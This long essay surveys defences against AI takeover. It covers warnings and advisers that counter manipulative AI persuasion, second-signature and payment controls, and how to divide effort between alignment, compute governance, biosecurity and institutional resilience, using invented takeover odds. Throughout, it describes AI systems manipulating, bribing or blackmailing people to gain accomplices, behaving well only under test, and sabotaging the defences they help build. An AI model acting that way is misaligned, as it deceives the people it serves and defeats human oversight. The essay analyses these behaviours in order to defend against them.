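Warnings about motive work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short text before a political conversation with an AI. The text explained that developers or users can instruct AI systems to persuade, and that the systems may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue added no significant protection. The warning did not measurably reduce participants' general trust in AI.

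Labels and warnings may have had different results because a label tells people who the author is, while a warning tells them what the author is trying to do. Participants read the warning only minutes before the conversation, so it is unknown whether a warning would still protect people months later. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Fan and colleagues tested a longer intervention. Participants either played a game as a language model in training or watched a video about the history of AI. The game lowered the odds of giving in to a persuasive AI by 42%. If half of untrained people would give in, about 37% of trained people would. The study had only 274 participants, though, so the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

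Poonsiriwong and colleagues also briefed some people in advance about manipulative behaviour by chatbots. These people followed about 60% of the AI's slanted recommendations, compared with 72% in the group without help. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only 30 people, so the result doesn't contradict the larger trial.

### Checks that don't rely on judgement

An employee who gets a surprising email from a manager can confirm the instruction through a second channel, such as by calling the manager on a number already on file. This works however convincing the email is, because the employee doesn't have to judge it. An impostor would have to control the phone line as well as the email account. The check fails if the manager has come to trust the AI and gave the order at its suggestion, because the manager will truthfully confirm it.

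Requiring a second signature can help protect against manipulation of a single approver. In a UK test in July 2026, an AI pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mitchell's *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (2026) reports that the case led cybersecurity specialists to warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. As with approval rules inside institutions, a second signature helps only if the second person reviews the matter independently.

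A waiting period before someone acts on a request gives pressure time to fade. AI's effect on opinions declines over time, which suggests that waiting could help, but researchers measured the decline after months, and a rule for urgent payments might allow only a day. The AI could also send more messages during that day. Waiting periods are probably most useful when the person must discuss the request with a colleague before the period ends. Organisations also need exceptions for real emergencies, and they should decide in advance who may grant them, because an AI would try to make its request look like an emergency.

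Limiting an AI's ability to pay people for help takes other controls. Banks already have to identify their customers and look for suspicious transfers, which makes payments harder for an AI with no legal identity. A human helper with a company and a clean record would remove that obstacle. Many small firms spend £100,000 a month on wages, so paying 100 people £1,000 each need not stand out. Employers can also ask staff with sensitive access to declare outside income. That rule applies whether the payer is an AI or a person, though a dishonest employee can lie.

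Blackmail works when the victim fears exposure more than doing what the blackmailer asks. An employer can weaken it by promising not to punish staff who report a threat, even if the report reveals something embarrassing, and by moving them off the sensitive task until the matter is settled. Neither step requires knowing whether the blackmailer is a person or an AI.

### What developers can test

Developers can measure how manipulative a model is before they release it. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat on every new model, but the model being persuaded may be easier or harder to fool than a person. Fan and colleagues adapted the same task for human participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment shows that developers could also measure real behaviour.

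A test of ability shows how well a model persuades when told to, but developers also need to know whether it would manipulate people without being told to. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that manipulation can arise without anyone planning it, because training on users' preferences can reward flattering or agreeable answers. Even a thorough test covers only the models developers submit, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

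### An adviser on the user's side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that is loyal to them, runs on their own device and analyses what a superhuman persuader is doing. This AI would be slightly weaker than the persuader. He points to a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours as an early example. Getting everyone to use such an AI quickly would be very hard, but he thinks much of the benefit would come from equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

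Two trials suggest what such an adviser could do. In one, Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that was secretly pushing a harmful aim. For about half of them, the screen marked manipulative passages and explained what the AI's aim might be. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the harmful aim than the other group's did.

The tool could read the manipulator's own plan, which no real adviser would be able to do. Two researchers who looked for manipulation in the text alone agreed only moderately about which tactics appeared in 100 replies. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for agreement with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

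In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested four versions of a monitor that relied only on the conversation. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes gave slanted recommendations. A version that showed a dismissible warning at the relevant moment significantly reduced how often people followed those recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. A version that made people type a response before continuing did no better and may have done worse.

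This monitor caught nearly nine of the ten manipulative messages that the researchers had planned for each person, but it also raised about four false alarms over the other 18 messages. Real conversations would contain far less manipulation. If one message in 100 were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 25 false alarms for every correct one. People learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong, so a monitor for daily use would have to be much more accurate, or warn people only before consequential decisions.

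### Who controls the adviser?

Whoever controls an adviser could misuse it. A company that sold both the chatbot and the adviser could make the adviser lenient towards the chatbot. An employer or government that supplied the adviser could use it to steer people. Someone who accepted all of its verdicts would be easy to manipulate through it, and if everybody used the same adviser, an AI that took control of it would reach everybody at once.

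Running the adviser on the user's own device prevents some of this, because nobody else can quietly change it remotely. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download partly for this reason. But somebody still has to train the model. In the discussion that Kokotajlo began, one commenter challenged Buterin to write out his alternative scenario in detail and predicted that he would struggle to explain how the adviser gets built. If AI systems do most of the programming by then, the AI doing the persuading, or a closely related one, might also build the adviser.

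People could train AI advisers and freeze them before dangerous AI systems exist, so that those systems could have no part in making the advisers. But the advisers would fall further behind the AI they were meant to watch, so the proposal depends on whether a weak adviser can protect someone from a strong persuader.

An AI adviser can help protect people from a manipulative AI without having to win the argument. It can check 37 claims in the time a person takes to read one, notice that a request breaks a company rule, and remind the user to ring the sender. These simple checks would stop a good deal of fraud and impersonation. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. A persuader could therefore mislead people by choosing which true things to mention, and a fact-checker would find no false claims. An adviser weaker than the persuader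 would probably miss the omissions, because noticing them takes knowledge of the subject.

Using advisers from several makers would help if the makers did not all train them the same way. Organisations could also check an adviser by sending staff harmless practice attempts at manipulation and counting how many it flags. These precautions matter most for people with unusual authority. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, warn that people who oversee AI may also be targets, although the eight experts they surveyed disagreed about where the risk is greatest.

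### How many people have to resist?

| Defence | Works best against | How an AI's helpers could weaken it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI text | Very little, on present evidence | Send the text under their own names | Dependent |
| Warnings and training | Persuasion | Make the request in person, where a warning about AI seems irrelevant | Partly dependent |
| Second-channel identity checks | Deception about identity | Confirm the order themselves | Partly dependent |
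| Waiting periods and second signatures | Persuasion and threats | Provide the second signature | Partly dependent |
| Payment controls | Payment | Pay from their own accounts | Dependent |
| Developers' tests | Persuasion by the tested models | Play down a bad result | Partly dependent |
| A separate AI adviser | Persuasion and deception | Tamper with the adviser or its updates | Partly dependent |

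None of these defences is independent, because each relies on other people or on systems that people maintain. Their value also depends on how many people the AI needs to manipulate. A warning that halves the AI's effect on each person removes about half the danger if the AI is trying to shift an election, but much less if it needs only one accomplice.

Suppose 1% of the people an AI approaches would help it. If it approaches 100 people, the chance that at least one agrees is about 63%. A warning that cut the rate to 0.5% would lower that chance to about 39%, but if the AI approached 1,000 people, it would still almost certainly find someone who agrees.

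Lowering the share of people who agree to help an AI also makes the AI more likely to be exposed, because it must approach more people and any of them might report it. Suppose that 2% of the people it approaches do so. If 1% agree to help, the AI must approach 100 people to get one helper on average, and the chance that nobody reports it is about 13%. If only 0.5% agree, it must approach 200 people, and that chance falls to about 2%. This protection depends on people being able to recognise an approach and knowing where to report it.

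Recognizing manipulation may be the harder part. In the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80% of participants did not flag a single manipulative message, although they had a button for it. The warning that changed people's choices did not make them flag more messages. An adviser could report suspicious approaches automatically, but many people would refuse to use one that passed their private conversations to somebody else.

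## How should effort be divided between these strategies?

No government or developer has enough money and skilled people to pursue every strategy at full strength. The table compares the five strategies with the dependent measures, such as emergency shutdown and caps on robots. It adds a fourth takeover route, robots, in which an AI uses machines and industry of its own. The times are rough judgements.

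| Strategy | Routes it covers | Class | Who must act | Time needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | All, if they work | Alignment independent, interpretability partly dependent | AI developers | Unknown | A hidden mistake, a model that behaves well only under test, or one careless developer |
| Compute governance | All, by limiting which systems exist | Partly dependent, and dependent after an escape | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies | Months for rules, years for deals between rivals | Cheaper training, smuggling, or a major country that refuses |
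| Institutional resilience | Institutions, and people in part | Partly dependent, except the practised ability to work without AI | Governments, companies, courts | Months for approval rules, years for skills | Officials who all rely on the same AI |
| Biosecurity | Pandemic | Clean air and protective equipment independent, the rest not | Governments, DNA suppliers, building owners | Months for respirators, years for buildings | Patchy coverage or lost funding |
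| Defences against manipulation | People, and institutions in part | Partly dependent or dependent | Employers, banks, developers | Weeks for identity checks, unknown for good AI advisers | One accomplice in the right post |
| Dependent measures | Robots, and the early stages of other routes | Mostly dependent | Governments, data-centre operators, robot makers | Months for shutdown laws, years for worldwide caps | Human helpers, copies abroad, or self-sufficient AI |

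Which of these strategies should come first depends partly on how likely each route is. Nobody has measured these likelihoods, but made-up numbers can illustrate the choice.

### An illustration with invented chances

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, made up of 10% through people, 10% through institutions, 5% through a pandemic and 5% through robots. Each takeover counts under only one route, to keep the sums simple.

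Four programmes compete for support. The first halves the danger from the robot route, perhaps with a worldwide cap. The second halves the danger from the pandemic route. The third strengthens institutions, which halves the danger from the route through institutions and cuts the danger from the route through people by a quarter, since officials who check one another are harder to deceive. The fourth is alignment research, which has a one-in-three chance of removing the danger on every route.

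The right-hand column keeps the total at 30% but assumes that robots are much the likeliest route.

| Programme | People 10, institutions 10, pandemic 5, robots 5 | People 4, institutions 4, pandemic 2, robots 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Halve the robot route | 27.5% | 20% |
| Halve the pandemic route | 27.5% | 29% |
| Strengthen institutions | 22.5% | 27% |
| Alignment that works one time in three | 20% | 20% |

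A programme aimed at one route reduces the total chance by that route's chance multiplied by the share the programme blocks. Halving the robot route therefore removes 2.5 percentage points in one column and 10 in the other. Alignment gives 20% in both columns because it acts on the total, however that total is split between the routes.

The robot programme beats the institutional one only if the robot route is more than one and a half times as likely as either the route through people or the route through institutions, assuming those two are equally likely. Someone who thinks an AI could win control through a company or a ministry long before it had robots should put the institutional programme first, while someone who expects capable robots soon and doubts that people would obey an AI should put the robot programme first.

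Cost can change the order again. If the alignment programme cost ten times as much as the pandemic programme, it would remove 1 point per unit of money, while the pandemic programme would remove 2.5. The pandemic programme would then be the better one to fund first, but it could never remove more than the 5 points on the pandemic route.

The figures also overstate the benefit of programmes that block a single route, because an AI that cannot use one route may try another. If the pandemic programme blocked takeovers amounting to 2.5 percentage points, but the AI succeeded some other way in two-fifths of those cases, the total would fall only to 28.5%. However, the table leaves out natural outbreaks and attacks by people, and protection against those would justify funding biosecurity even if it prevented no takeovers.

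### If no defence can hold a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would reject the idea that an outside defence could halve the risk from any route once a superintelligence exists. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they and several co-authors at the institute argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be wrong. They conclude that building one with anything like today's methods would probably end in human extinction.

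They expect so little time to prepare because of how quickly AI improved at the game of Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general ability rose that abruptly, researchers would have little chance to test defences against a roughly human-level system. They would have built those defences against attacks that people can think of, and a superintelligence could think of others.

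On this view the only safe choice is not to build it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, Soares puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 50%. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems but let specialised work on cancer or self-driving cars continue. In the illustration, a ban that held half the time would cut the total from 30% to 15% in both columns, because a system that is never built cannot use any route.

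In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die without a ban would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. They add that any leader who disagreed would face a coalition ready to act in self-defence.

That answer depends on convincing the leaders first. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, doubts that a treaty could even pass the US Senate. He also told Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that nobody yet has the technology to check with confidence that China has stopped. Harris still expects a deal to follow an AI disaster with a large death toll, so he wants enforcement tools ready beforehand.

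A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no special concern for people could probably kill us. But it argues that Yudkowsky and Soares do far too little to defend their book's other assumptions.

I think Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strong for a system vastly more able than people and much weaker for the systems that would come before it. OpenAI's July agents were dangerous, but people stopped them. A ban would also need officials who could count chips and resist an AI's bribes or arguments, so even someone who agreed with them would have reason to fund compute governance and institutional resilience.

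### Making the world harder to take over

Buterin disputes the premise that everyone else stops advancing while one AI grows stronger. In *My response to AI 2027*, he notes that the AI 2027 scenario has an AI covering prairies and icecaps with factories by 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI could do that, the second strongest could fit sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. If he is right, people can change how easily the leading AI could defeat everyone else.

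He applies the same reasoning to hacking. A very capable AI that only attackers had would find many flaws in existing software. But if such tools were openly available, developers would run them before release and leave attackers little to find. His evidence for the trend is thin, a graph of bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile, and he admits to being more optimistic than most specialists. His better argument is that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

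Buterin therefore wants local authorities to run defences that protect everyone in advance, rather than one power to watch the world for threats. He also wants AI abilities spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead. He thinks building a single dominant AI and trusting its alignment would make people less safe, because nobody would have countermeasures if the alignment failed.

Some of these strategies work against each other. If anyone can download a strong model, a city can defend itself without relying on one company, but an attacker can also retrain the model to drop its refusals. Export controls that preserve one country's lead by slowing its rivals also concentrate the abilities Buterin wants to spread. People dividing a budget therefore have to choose between some strategies as well as decide how much to spend on each.

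Buterin agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more than this suggests. He still favours alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies and a slower approach to superintelligence, which he thinks would be less dangerous in ten years than in three. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and says secure-chip technology could help inspectors verify compliance. His main fear is that military projects would win exemptions.

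His defences work only if no single AI controls or hacks all of them and people still want to defend themselves. Meeting those conditions would require institutional resilience and protection against manipulation, so his position does not justify spending on air filters alone.

### Using AI for defence in a short window

Cotra would use AI itself for protection. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in making later AI safe. She thinks the critical period would begin once AI had automated most AI research, and that reaching vastly superhuman systems from there might take about 12 months by default.

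During those months, companies would move AI labour from building better AI to alignment, finding and repairing security flaws, biodefence and helping people reach sound decisions together. One argument for this is that people have often used a technology to counter the dangers it created. Cars helped criminals escape quickly, for example, but the police also got cars.

The plan also lets a company choose how much to slow down, since it can shift any share of its AI labour to defence. Cotra would like the transition to take ten years or more. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then make a sudden jump.

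All this requires a warning period of at least six months or so, because nobody could respond if AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks. All this also requires AI systems that are good at more than AI research. To provide the warning, Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every few months, whether or not they release a product, and to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews.

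Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that companies won't redirect enough AI labour to safety. They have given no figures for how they would split that labour, and each would fear losing ground to rivals. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 skilled researchers might assign 100 of them to safety, or 0.1%. Outside groups could buy AI labour for defence themselves, but the leading company might refuse to sell its best model, or the price of computing might rise sharply. She suggests that foundations prepare by owning chips or shares in chipmakers.

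A deeper objection is that the plan itself could hand control to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either puts AI systems in charge of the future or is at least as bad. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using well-aligned AI to monitor other AI systems. The proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce.

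### A developer's mix

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a broader mix of strategies in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Developers would train a model to have a stable character and values, use interpretability to check whether the training worked, and monitor for problems once the model is in use. He also wants companies to publish what they find, and laws to make the less careful ones do so.

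Amodei does not count on AI's lack of a body for protection, pointing out that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He does rely on the physical chip supply, though, and calls denying China advanced chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action available. This is meant to give democracies a lead they can use to build AI carefully.

On biology, he gives priority to safeguards on AI models. Anthropic runs software that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, which uses close to 5% of the computing needed to run some models. He expects less from defences against an outbreak, because a pathogen spreads by itself while governments have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. That is a good argument about vaccines, but air filters installed before an outbreak don't need that kind of response.

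In January 2026, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, but by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities. He cited the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His first step was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies, and Anthropic committed itself to that alone.

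In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a five-part law, including audits and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

Amodei knows these systems from the inside, which counts in favour of his view, but he also runs a company that a ban would badly damage. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or how Amodei would find out if it were not. thezvi also reports that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Careless companies could meet a duty to publish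 risk reports without changing much. A mix of strategies that begins with alignment therefore also needs officials who can check a company's work and overrule it.

### Counting on the years before robots

Lee's forecast supports less urgent priorities. If AI will need tens of millions of workers for decades, an AI that turned against people could not wipe them out, and we could learn from its failures. Researchers would have time to solve alignment with better tools than today's. The least demanding useful policy for now might be to watch the robot industry and AI's supply chain and act when either changes.

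The size of this benefit depends on how much time passes between AI that can do any remote job and AI that can operate without people. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI systems to be better than the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. They might then need only a year or two to control enough machines to run their own supply chain, with people building the first robots for them. Lee thinks the gap would last decades.

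If an AI can rule through people while it still depends on them, even Lee's longer gap protects only against extermination. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years and wants companies to slow down now, until they have the security and management to slow down more sharply later. His timetable leaves almost none of Lee's decades for trial and error.

Lee's forecast is also an odd reason to limit robots. The more certain someone is that capable robots are decades away, the less the robot route should concern them in the near term, and the less they should expect a cap to achieve. Somebody who trusts the forecast should spend those decades on the routes that are already open.

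### When strategies fail together

Adding up the benefits of several strategies assumes that one can fail while the others still work. In the illustration's first column, the institutional and pandemic programmes together cut the total from 30% to 20%. Alignment that works one time in three then leaves two-thirds of that 20%, or 13.3%.

If AI systems designed those defences and would sabotage them if misaligned, the defences would be unnecessary in the one case in three where alignment works and would fail in the other two, leaving the danger there at 30%. The total risk would be 20%, the same as with alignment alone. If sabotage ruined the defences in only half of the cases where alignment fails, the total would be 16.7%.

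Cotra takes this possibility seriously. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep a biological threat in reserve would have as much reason to do poor work on biodefence as on alignment. It would also have reason to sabotage tools that helped people think clearly, because they might then realise it was misaligned. A company that used one model for all three jobs could lose all three defences at once.

Having many AI systems check one another may not solve this, because systems trained in similar ways can share weaknesses. Amodei adds that they might all derive from a very small number of base models.

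Reducing a shared cause of failure can help more than improving each safeguard. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance of something that disables all of them, the figure rises to about 2.1%. Improving every safeguard until it fails 5% of the time lowers the total only to about 2.0%. Halving the chance of the shared cause instead lowers it to about 1.1%.

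Sabotage by one model is only one way that several strategies could fail together. The same few executives might control the alignment tests, the emergency switch and the reports to government. A sudden jump in AI's abilities could leave every strategy unfinished. If voters came to think the danger was imaginary, they might stop paying for any of the strategies.

The dependent measures could also fail together. The same network of helpers could defeat shutdown, a robot cap and supply cuts, so a government that relied on all three might not have three separate layers of protection. A fourth dependent measure would add less protection than one that helpers cannot defeat.

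Clean air, protective equipment and crews who can run essential services by hand are the clearest examples. None of them needs an AI's designs, but they take a long time to put in place. Cotra singles out stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines as work for people to start early, because AI may become good at dangerous things before it can help much with making and storing protection.
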